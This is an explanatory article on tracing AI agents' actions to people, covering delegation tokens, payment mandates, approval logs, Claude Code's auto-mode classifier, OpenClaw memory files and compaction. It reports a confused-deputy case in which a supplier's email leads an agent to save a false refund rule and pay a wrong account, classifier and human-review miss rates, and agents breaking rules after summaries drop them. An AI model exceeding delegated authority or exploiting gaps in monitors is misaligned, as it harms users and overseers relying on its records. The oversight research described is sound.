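The agent can store a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it trades for new access tokens. RFC 8693 allows this for cases where the user is absent. Each new access token correctly names Alice and the agent, but it looks the same as one the agent obtained while she was present.

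The agent can instead run under its own authority. The agent is then the subject, so this is neither impersonation nor delegation. Someone reading the log would no longer infer that Alice was involved that night, but they also couldn't trace the run to her, even though her instruction caused it.

The third option is to ask Alice for approval. Under the Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard, the authorisation server sends a request to the user's phone, and the agent waits for the answer or carries on with other work. Alice was presumably asleep, so the $480 refund would have waited until morning, which would have done no harm. This would not work for hundreds of payments a night, because people who receive that many requests start approving them without reading them.

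Either of the first two options is adequate if the log also records that a timer started the run and links to the instruction of 1 June, because the token alone contains neither detail.

### How many organisations can trace an action

Most evidence on practice comes from surveys paid for by companies that sell identity software. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, whose product manages the identities of people and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions in all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not do so in any, and 16% were unsure (Cloud Security Alliance, *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026).

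Strata says the 28% of organisations can trace actions back to "a human sponsor", but the Cloud Security Alliance's wording is "to a human or system", which is easier to satisfy. A company that could trace the refund to its scheduling system, but not to Alice, could have answered yes. If the question used the alliance's wording, the share that can always find a person is probably below 28%.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a second survey by the same alliance, which collected 228 responses in January 2026 with money and help on the questions from Aembit, another identity company. In this survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the "underlying context or initiator", with 25% agreeing strongly and 44% somewhat. The difference in wording probably explains why 69% is so much higher than the first survey's 28%. People who can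 trace only some actions could agree somewhat with the second survey's statement but answer "only in some environments" in the first. If so, the two surveys are fairly consistent, and about a quarter of organisations are confident that they can trace agents' actions everywhere.

The alliance announced the main result of Baron's survey as *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The figure, 68%, counts every respondent who did not say they could tell the two apart "very clearly", so some of them may be able to do it fairly well.

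Baron's figures on accounts help explain the poor tracing. Respondents could choose several answers, and 43% said their agents used shared service accounts, 31% said agents ran under a human user's identity, and 36% gave agents a dedicated identity. A third did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and another 9% said rarely or never. In the Strata survey, 44% used or planned to use static API keys.

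None of these respondents had to trace an actual action to prove their answer, and both sponsors benefit if the results look bad. But a source with less stake in the results supports the same conclusion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources, excluding vendor marketing. It found few documented deployments in which every consequential action could reliably be traced to a person, kept within what that person had delegated and challenged afterwards.

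### Mandates for agents that buy things

Inside one company, an investigator can use the authorisation server's records to see who delegated what. A shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent has no access to such records, so it needs evidence it can check itself if the customer later denies authorising the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through signed digital documents called mandates, which record what a user authorised.

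The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be open, meaning it states limits, or closed, meaning it applies to one specific order. South's 2025 paper uses the older names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

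Suppose Alice wants an agent to buy up to $200 of packing tape when the price drops. The agent drafts open mandates with those limits and includes its own public key, so that no other program can use them. Alice sees the limits and signs on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. When the price drops some nights later, the merchant sends the agent a signed order. The agent writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. A cryptographic hash ties both of these mandates to the order. The merchant and the payment companies check that the order fits Alice's limits, then issue signed receipts.

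AP2 therefore records something that the refund token leaves out, which is whether the person approved this transaction or only a set of limits.

| | User present | User not present |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The finished order and its payment | Limits on what the agent may buy and how it may pay |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The user | The agent, with a key included in the open mandates |
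| What a merchant can show in a dispute | That the user approved this order | That the order fits limits the user approved |

AP2 lets verifiers rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a credential that belongs to the user, but this weakens the evidence because the proof of Alice's approval then depends partly on the provider's honesty. The specification also doesn't say how long anyone must keep the mandates, how a dispute should use them or how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another. AP2 covers purchases, so it would not have applied to the wholesaler's refund. A similar scheme for refunds would have helped, because nobody at the wholesaler would have signed the $500 limit in the agent's note.

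AP2 is still at an early stage. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, and released version 0.2 the same day. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes plans to develop it alongside Verifiable Intent, a format from Mastercard and Google for proving to banks and merchants what a user approved. In July 2026, *AP2*, a tracking page by the software vendor Lumar, listed adoption as "early pilots" with a flat trend, and the adopters it named were still running trials.

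Card companies are also working on an approach. EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. The framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are already trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). An investigator may therefore have to read several kinds of mandate for some years.

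### Signatures for agents that browse

Some agents use no tokens or mandates. They operate a web browser and click through pages as a person would, often while logged in to the user's accounts. South considers it nearly impossible for a website to tell their actions from the user's.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, addresses part of this problem. The agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, and the site uses the matching public key to check which agent platform sent them. The check doesn't depend on the request's internet address, which is useful because agents often run on rented cloud machines whose addresses change. If Alice's browsing agent ordered tape from a supplier's website, the site could log that the order came through her account and which company's agent placed it.

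The signature identifies the platform, not the user, so the site would still need Alice's login to connect the order to her. A valid signature is good evidence that an agent sent the request, but an agent can leave it out, so a request without one didn't necessarily come from a person. In October 2025, South reported "significant traction" and named as collaborators Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, and the web infrastructure companies Cloudflare and Vercel. Such companies can turn on signature checking for many sites at once, but their support doesn't show how many sites check signatures or how many agents send them.

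### What a valid chain proves

Suppose the wholesaler had done all of this properly. The refund token lists Alice as its subject and the returns agent as its actor, comes from the right server, has not expired, and has a scope that covers refunds. The money still goes to the wrong account, even though the token passes every check.

A valid chain proves that authority passed from Alice to the agent, but not that Alice wanted this refund. The scope "refund:create" permits a payment to the wrong customer as well as one to the right customer. A narrower scope would rule out some mistakes, such as refunds above a certain amount, but Alice could not have listed the correct account for every return eleven days in advance, and doing so would have removed most of the need for an agent.

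The chain also omits the supplier. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping one map of who passed authority to whom and another of where the information came from. The supplier's email appears only on the second map. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Better tokens will make the log connect the refund to Alice more convincingly.

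Mandates only partly close this gap. Under AP2, the agent drafts the text that the user signs, and the specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Alice's signature would prove that she approved the limits on the screen. But if she had asked for "the usual tape" and the agent had written down the wrong width, the mandate would be valid even though the tape was useless to her. An investigator would have to read what she typed to find out what she meant.

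## Recording how people steered the agent: prompts, settings, approvals and interruptions

The words Alice typed belong in a steering record, a stored account of who steered an agent, when and how. She would also have been steering the agent if she had loosened a permission, approved an earlier refund or stopped it halfway through a run. A useful record has six kinds of entry.

| Entry | What to store | In the refund case |
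|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text, its author and the time | Alice's order of 1 June |
| Configuration change | The old and new values, and who changed them | The daily timer, and whoever switched it on |
| Approval or refusal | The request as the person saw it, the answer and the time taken | None for the $480 |
| Edit | The agent's version and the person's version | None, since nobody corrected the note |
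| Interruption | The step, the person and the reason | None |
| Unattended period | The last human input, and whether anyone had the session open | From Alice's last message to the refund and beyond |

An unattended period needs its own log entry because a gap could mean either that nobody steered the agent or that the harness failed to record the steering. The harness can remove the doubt by writing "no user connected, last human input 1 June" at the start of the 03:12 run. An entry showing a connected user is weaker evidence that someone was watching, since a person can leave a session open and walk away.

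Readers of a log can also misidentify who wrote a prompt. Models receive text under labels such as "user", but a message with that label may not come from a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as a user message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anyone who reads only the second agent's transcript could mistake the first agent for a human. The harness should therefore record whether each message came from a keyboard, a timer or another agent.

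Without that record, even the company that runs the model has to guess whether a person was involved. Anthropic also had Claude judge this for each of the roughly one million tool calls it had sampled from other companies' agents. Claude classified 73% of them as having a human in the loop. In samples that Anthropic's staff checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound.

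### Settings as standing approvals

A person can approve thousands of actions at once by changing a setting. Claude Code traditionally asked before it ran a command, but users could write "allow rules" that let certain commands run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

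The log of such a session contains no approvals, although somebody did authorise the commands by writing a rule, perhaps months earlier and with a much narrower use in mind. An investigator needs a link from each command to the rule that allowed it, along with the rule's author and date.

The record has to include the permission mode as well as the settings file, because the mode can change which rules apply. In Claude Code's newer "auto mode", the harness ignores the broadest allow rules but leaves them in the file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches modes. The record should also show who chose the mode. Since 14 August 2026, many new sessions have started in auto mode by Anthropic's default, and a company's administrator can impose a different default, so the absence of manual approval doesn't prove that the user turned it off.

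### Approval of every action

The design that looks most cautious makes the agent ask a person before each action. This produces a long list of commands, each with the approver's name, a time and the word "approved". Each entry proves that somebody using that account clicked a button before the command ran, but it is weak evidence that the person read or understood the command.

Claude Code users accept nearly all permission requests. Anthropic put the share at 93% in its earlier article and at 97% in August 2026. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. Measuring how well people review requests requires knowing which ones were dangerous.

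Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

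The 13.6% rate may not apply everywhere. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they also knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic also sells the automatic reviewer that the study favours. Still, the rate would have to be several times higher for a list of approvals to be good evidence of careful review.

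Suppose Alice reviews 1,000 requests from a wholesaler's returns agent, 10 of which are harmful. She catches one harmful request and approves the other 999 requests, including nine harmful ones.

| | Safe | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 990 | 9 | 999 |
| Refused | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The log now contains 999 approvals under Alice's name, including nine for harmful actions. Before she reviewed anything, the chance that a random request was harmful was 10 in 1,000, or 1.0%. Among the requests she approved it is

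$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{9}{999} \approx 0.9\%$$

so her approval hardly changes what an investigator should believe about any given action. It mainly makes her an easy person to blame.

A colleague who caught nine of the ten harmful requests would bring the figure down to 1 in 991, or about 0.1%. That colleague's log would contain 991 approvals, a rate of 99.1% against Alice's 99.9%. The two logs would look almost identical, even though the colleague caught nine times as many harmful requests as Alice.

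### What would make an approval informative

The log should keep the approval request exactly as it appeared on the screen. If Alice had seen only "Refund $480 for return 2093?", her approval would show that she accepted the amount, but not the account. The harness should also store the action it carried out, because an agent's description of an action can differ from the action. Human reviewers usually see the agent's own explanations, but Anthropic withholds them from its automatic reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

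The time between the request and the click can also help show whether Alice read what she approved. If she approved a forty-line script in half a second, she didn't read it. A delay of two minutes is harder to interpret, because she might have been reading or fetching coffee. Reviewing 1,000 requests takes a little over an hour at four seconds each and nearly 17 hours at a minute each, so a company shouldn't expect one person to approve that many carefully in an afternoon.

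An investigator can easily calculate a reviewer's refusal rate but can learn little from it alone. A reviewer who refused 30 of 1,000 requests might have caught 30 dangerous actions or disliked 30 harmless ones. Refusals are more useful when the reviewer's reasons are recorded. They also help an investigator notice when a reviewer who normally refuses some requests suddenly approves 400 in a row.

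The best evidence comes from seeded tests, where the operator inserts requests it knows are harmful and makes sure they can't run. Anthropic's experiment was a seeded test with one seed per person, and an operator can run similar tests during ordinary work. If the wholesaler sent Alice 20 fake refunds to obviously wrong accounts over a month and she refused three, her measured catch rate would be 15%. With such a small sample, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, but even 36% is too low to rely much on her approvals.

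Seeds should appear late in a session as well as early, and the log has to mark them afterwards so that nobody counts them as real incidents. They may make reviewers look better than they are, because people who expect tests pay more attention. If the seeded accounts are obviously wrong, the test measures only whether Alice notices them, but the refund of 12 June might have gone to an account that looked normal.

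### Approval of a plan, or only above a threshold

A person can approve a plan instead of approving each step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more with plans, although the two rates aren't quite comparable, since a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

An approved plan is good evidence of what a person wanted and which method they accepted. In the refund case, a plan might have read "refund all returns under $500 without approval, then email the customers". Alice would have had a decent chance of noticing that nobody at the wholesaler had made that rule. But the plan would not have contained the account number, which the agent chose only when it reached that return. An investigator who uses a plan as evidence has to check whether the agent's later actions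 departed from it.

Another option is to ask a person only about actions above some level of risk, such as refunds over $500. In SARC, Besanson's system of enforced checks, a rule that detects such an action suspends it and passes it to an "escalation router". The router sends the request to a suitable person, stores the decision and returns control to the agent. Each rule has a time limit, based on how long the action can wait or still be undone, and the system refuses the action if nobody answers in time. Besanson calls escalation without a time limit "deferred autonomy".

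This record shows that a person ruled on each action above the threshold, and when. The log should distinguish refusals by a person from refusals by timeout, because nobody may have seen a request that timed out. SARC's trace also holds the state before and after each action. An outside checker can use the trace to confirm that the system asked for a ruling whenever its rules required one, without needing access to the model. Besanson tested the design only in a simulated purchasing task, so the results don't show how well people rule on the requests they receive. People would receive fewer requests, which should help if fatigue is the problem, but testers in Anthropic's study missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

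No person appears in the record for actions below the approval threshold, so the threshold itself becomes an important piece of steering. If the wholesaler had set a $500 limit in its configuration, the $480 refund would still have gone through at 03:12. But the lack of approval would then have resulted from the wholesaler's own decision, recorded with a date and a name, rather than from a sentence in a supplier's email.

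### A classifier in place of the person

In auto mode, Claude Code sends risky actions to a classifier, a separate language model call that decides whether to allow them. According to Anthropic, reading files and editing files inside the project need no check, because such edits are easy to review and reverse. For most other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

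The classifier did far better than people in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to just 89.6%.

Other tests gave different miss rates. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true figure could be between about 9% and 30%. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked a later version with artificial examples. Anthropic then strengthened it, and the miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the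 experiment still got through (Willison, 2026, in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in text the agent reads.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because a model graded the sessions and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

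An automatic reviewer has an advantage over a person for attribution because an investigator can test it afterwards. If the operator kept the classifier's version, rules and inputs, the investigator can run it repeatedly on the same action, as with the agent's own model. The same test isn't possible with Alice, because nobody can return her to the state she was in after her fiftieth request that afternoon.

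But a decision to allow an action is not proof that the user consented to it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. "Authorised by user" in such a log records the classifier's interpretation, so an investigator should check it against the user's words.

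The classifier's record is also poor evidence of where a detail came from. Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it can't distinguish a job identifier the agent found in a database from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against hidden instructions. The account ending 4471 would raise the same problem. A classifier given only Alice's order and the refund request might block the payment as a guess or allow it, but its record would not show where the account number came from.

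### Watching, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

People can also steer an agent by watching it work and interrupting it. An interruption is better evidence than an approval that the person was present and had noticed something, because it takes effort and usually comes with a correction.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). If a log doesn't record the reason, someone reading it could mistake a satisfied user who stopped the agent early for a worried one.

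A lack of interruptions is weak evidence of whether anyone was watching the agent. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's stopping. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to intervene. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn. The log would be the same whether a person watched all of a long turn or none of it, unless the harness recorded when the user last scrolled, typed or opened a file.

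The agent can also stop to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches. The steering record should include both the user's answers and the options offered, because when a person picks one of three approaches, the agent has already decided which three to offer.

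Review afterwards leaves a record of the result and of who accepted it. It suits work that can be undone, such as changes to a draft or to unreleased code. The best evidence of a real review is an edit. If an agent wrote 200 lines and a person rewrote 30, comparing the versions shows where the person paid attention and what they changed. If the person accepted the file unchanged, it may have needed no edits, or they may not have read it. Reviewing a payment after it is made is too late to prevent that loss, but it can prevent the next one. If someone at the wholesaler had checked the night's refunds each morning, the record would at least show when the company first had a chance to notice the error.

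### Authorship marks in software

Programmers were keeping public records of who did what long before agents existed. They save changes in units called commits, and each commit's message can end with short labelled lines called trailers. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the trailer "Signed-off-by" names the person who certifies that they have the right to submit the code. In 2026 the kernel's developers tried to add another trailer for AI help, and the attempt shows how hard it is to keep a steering record that depends on people's goodwill.

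The rule grew out of a meeting of kernel maintainers in 2025. As It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) recounts, the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy under which people would disclose their tools and remain accountable for their patches. He promised to write it down but didn't commit to enforcing it. The policy came out with Linux 7.0. It asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer with the agent's name and the model's version, for example:

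```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The last two words are the names of code-checking tools.

By July some developers wanted to drop the requirement to disclose LLM help with patches. Pinchart's (2026) reply, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes Jeff Layton's objections that not everyone followed the rule, that it gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody had explained what the information was for. In the same discussion, two maintainers said they used the disclosure to decide how to review a patch, though one added that a plain sentence would do as well as a tag. In another message, someone asked how much help should count, since the policy did not distinguish a patch that a model wrote in one go from one that a person had carefully checked.

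Later that month, Corbet (2026) circulated a compromise, the patch *coding-assistants*, which would have shortened the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches. One reply suggested listing what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. That would help an investigator more than "LLM" alone, but the short form would still omit the model's version. If a particular model turned out to introduce a certain kind of bug, nobody could use the tags to find its other commits.

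In October Levin himself proposed removing the requirement. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the coming version had the tag, but developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. The tag was therefore fair evidence that AI had helped with a commit, but anyone checking a commit could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

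*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the removal as decided, but Linuxiac noted a day later that the maintainers had not yet merged it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now has no section on the tag, so the change has apparently gone through. The kernel has thus largely given up on a permanent record of what produced its code. It still records who answers for the code, because the guidance bans AI agents from adding "Signed-off-by" and requires a human to add that line, review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

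Some of that information may survive in cover letters, the emails that introduce sets of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but want the explanation in the cover letter. This helps reviewers at the time, but is less convenient for someone who investigates a bug years later and has to match each commit to an old email. LPAR complains that nobody will be able to tell easily whether a language model introduced a defect. That's fair, but so many tags were missing under the old rule that nobody could have told reliably then either.

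A harness could add the mark itself whenever an agent writes code, so that the record wouldn't depend on a contributor's memory or on the model following an instruction. The mark should identify the session and the lines involved, since one commit can mix code from a person and an agent. An investigator could then trace a particular line to the prompts, approvals and edits behind it, provided somebody had kept the session. Code that a person copied by hand from a chat window would still be unmarked.

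## Recording what carries over between actions: memory, configuration and scheduled tasks

A complete record of how people steered the agent during the refund would still omit the rule that allowed the payment, because the agent had saved that rule in its own notes. An investigator therefore also needs a history of the agent's persistent state, which can be stored in at least seven places.

| Place | Who can write to it | When the model receives it again | What an ordinary log shows |
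|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The user, the model and its tools, through the harness | At every step, until the harness shortens or resets it | That messages and calls took place, but often not their text |
| Summaries of a long history | A model, at the harness's request | At later steps of the session | At most that the harness made a summary |
| Memory files and databases | The agent, background jobs and people | At the start of a session, or when a search finds an entry | Perhaps a write, but rarely its text or source |
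| Configuration the agent can edit | People and the agent | At the start of a session | Little, unless somebody versions the files |
| Scheduled jobs | People, and agents with a scheduling tool | Each time the timer fires | The run, but not always who set it up |
| The working directory | The agent, its scripts, other programs and people | When the agent opens a file | Edits through the agent's file tool, but few changes by scripts |
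| Outside services | The agent, and often strangers | When a tool reads the data back | Two separate calls with no link between them |

OpenClaw is an open-source harness for personal agents that appeared in November 2025. OpenClaw's *Provenance* describes an audit ledger that records identities, actions and outcomes but never stores prompts, message bodies, tool arguments or filenames. The ledger could show that the agent wrote a file on 1 June, but not which file or what the agent put in it.

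Other systems divide their storage differently. According to AAIF's *Agent memory*, Claude Code keeps durable context in files, while LangGraph, a framework for building agents, separates the saved state of one conversation from stores that several conversations share. An investigator has to find out which stores a harness uses before searching them.

### OpenClaw's files

OpenClaw is a convenient example because it keeps most of its state in text files that anyone can open. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the contents of the agent's folder. The main files are:

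- SOUL.md, which sets the agent's personality, tone and boundaries;
- AGENTS.md, which contains operating instructions, including how to use memory;
- MEMORY.md, for long-term facts and decisions;
- dated daily notes, for observations made during work;
- HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist for runs that a timer starts.

The harness normally loads SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md at the start of a session. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that today's and yesterday's daily notes load after a reset. The agent has to search for older ones. Suppose the wholesaler's agent ran on OpenClaw and saved the refund rule in its daily note of 1 June. By 12 June that note would no longer load automatically, so the agent must have found the rule in a search, or something must have copied it into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw does such copying in a background job called "dreaming", in which a model merges useful notes into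 long-term memory.

A heartbeat run starts every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. The harness sends a fixed prompt as a user message, telling the model to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short acknowledgement, which the harness discards. These runs normally take place in the agent's main session, with the conversation history available. The operator can instead choose a fresh session for each run or load only HEARTBEAT.md, so an investigator needs to know the settings as well as the contents of the file. OpenClaw has a separate scheduler for exact times such as 03:12.

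The chat window hides heartbeat prompts and routine acknowledgements, although the transcript can keep them. An agent could run sixteen times between 23:00 and 07:00 without any sign of it in the chat window.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md as human-written files that define an agent's behaviour. People often write the first version, but they may not have written the current one. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, as of May 2026, encouraged the agent to update its files and included a request to tell the user if it changed SOUL.md. The default AGENTS.md allowed the agent to update MEMORY.md without asking permission and to edit HEARTBEAT.md, and instructed it to add lessons it had learned to AGENTS.md itself.

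By October, OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* listed AGENTS.md as written only by humans. An investigator can tell whether that is true on a given machine only by checking the agent's file permissions and the file's history. Asking the model to tell the user about changes works only if the model complies.

### How much configuration changes behaviour

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of what these files do. The study ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. A timer started each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent. All thirteen had the same HEARTBEAT.md, with steps for checking notifications, reading the feed, commenting and posting.

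The control agent used OpenClaw's default files and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four other agents had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md that combined high or low autonomy with memory on or off. The researchers gave no agent write access to its SOUL.md because the earlier case of the agent MJ Rathbun had made them wary of personality drift.

| What differed from the control | Average words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities the agent took part in |
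|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the control) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| SOUL.md | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| The model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| AGENTS.md | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

Changing SOUL.md alone produced a 28-fold range in length. This is less surprising given that the file of the tersest agent, Oracle, stated that one precise sentence beats a paragraph. The results for AGENTS.md are harder to predict from its text. An agent called Ghost, with cautious rules and no memory, took part in eleven communities, more than any other agent. Sentinel had the same cautious rules but kept its memory, and took part in only four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't settle into familiar communities.

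Each version had only one agent, so small differences, such as 84 words against 93, could be chance. The timer's prompt mentioned the SOUL.md personality for the control but not for the agents with other models, so differences between those agents and the control could come from the model or the prompt. The study measured style, which configuration may change more readily than it changes a decision about money.

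Even so, the agent whose SOUL.md file gave it an argumentative personality used three times as many disagreement phrases as the control, which ran on the same model. If an agent suddenly becomes quarrelsome, an investigator should compare the dated versions of its files before attributing the change to the model.

### Summaries that leave out a restriction

Many harnesses shorten a long history by having a model summarise the older part, a step called compaction. A summary can describe the current task well and still omit a rule that someone stated at the start.

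In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply Claude Code's compaction prompt to 20 production agent configurations. After one round, 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds, 10% did. If every round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only about 4% would have survived all five ($0.53^5 \approx 0.04$), so a rule that survives the first round is somewhat more likely to survive later rounds.

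An agent may break a rule that is missing from its context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this by giving agents a rule, such as a $100 spending limit, then a long series of harmless tasks, and then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule when the full history was in context. After one compaction, they broke rules in 30% of runs. For the spending limit, the rate rose by 43 percentage points.

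Chen also checked the summaries for five of the models. The agents broke the rule 38% of the time when it was missing from the summary and never when it was still there. Chen had set tight word limits for the summaries and designed every final request to conflict with a rule, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary work. But the difference is a good reason to read the summary before deciding that an agent disregarded an instruction.

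The effect of compaction depends heavily on where a rule is stored. In a smaller test with three models, compaction did no harm when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. If Alice had typed "ask me before paying a new account" on 1 June, her restriction would have been a standing instruction, the most vulnerable of these.

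A model may break a rule because a different model left it out of a summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in one of 15 runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in eight of 15 when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. A log should therefore record which model and prompt produced each summary, because they can differ from those that produced the action.

Repeated compaction can make summaries harder to check. *CliffCompaction* (2026) points out that common methods fold old summaries into new ones, which produces "a summary of summaries". OpenClaw has a built-in method that works this way. *CliffCompaction* proposes summarising only the latest stretch of work and discarding the previous summary. Each summary is then one step from the original text, which makes it easier to check. But a rule stated on 1 June disappears at the second compaction unless it has come up again. The rule's influence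 can persist through the agent's own later behaviour, in which case the investigator will find the effect in the context but not the rule.

The proposed remedies treat rules separately from everything else. Chen's software puts each rule back into the context after every compaction, which reduced violations to 0% and added about 47 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). Zerhoudi and colleagues use a model to identify rules, keep them in full, and have software check that each one is in the result. Their method retained 96% of the rules over five rounds. Both methods need someone or something to recognise a sentence as a rule first.

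### Notes without a source

The note "refunds under $500 need no approval" remained intact, but it doesn't show whose rule it was. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes provenance, the record of where information came from, as "usually the first casualty of consolidation". When a model merges several notes into one statement, it tends to lose their sources.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) argues that plain-text memory also obscures how much authority a statement has. It proposes a structured format that ties each claim to its evidence, and reports consistent gains over existing memory systems on two long-term memory benchmarks. Better recall is useful, but an investigator also needs the details that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists for a memory entry: its source, the circumstances in which the agent retrieved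 it, the period for which it is valid, any conflicts with other entries and its influence on later actions.

OpenClaw stores some of this in a database, outside the text of the note. Each indexed piece of memory has one of four origins: the owner, the agent (working from the owner's content), an untrusted outside source, or the system. The agent can write "Alice approved this" in a note, but this does not change the recorded origin. Dreaming excludes anything with an untrusted or system origin from long-term memory.

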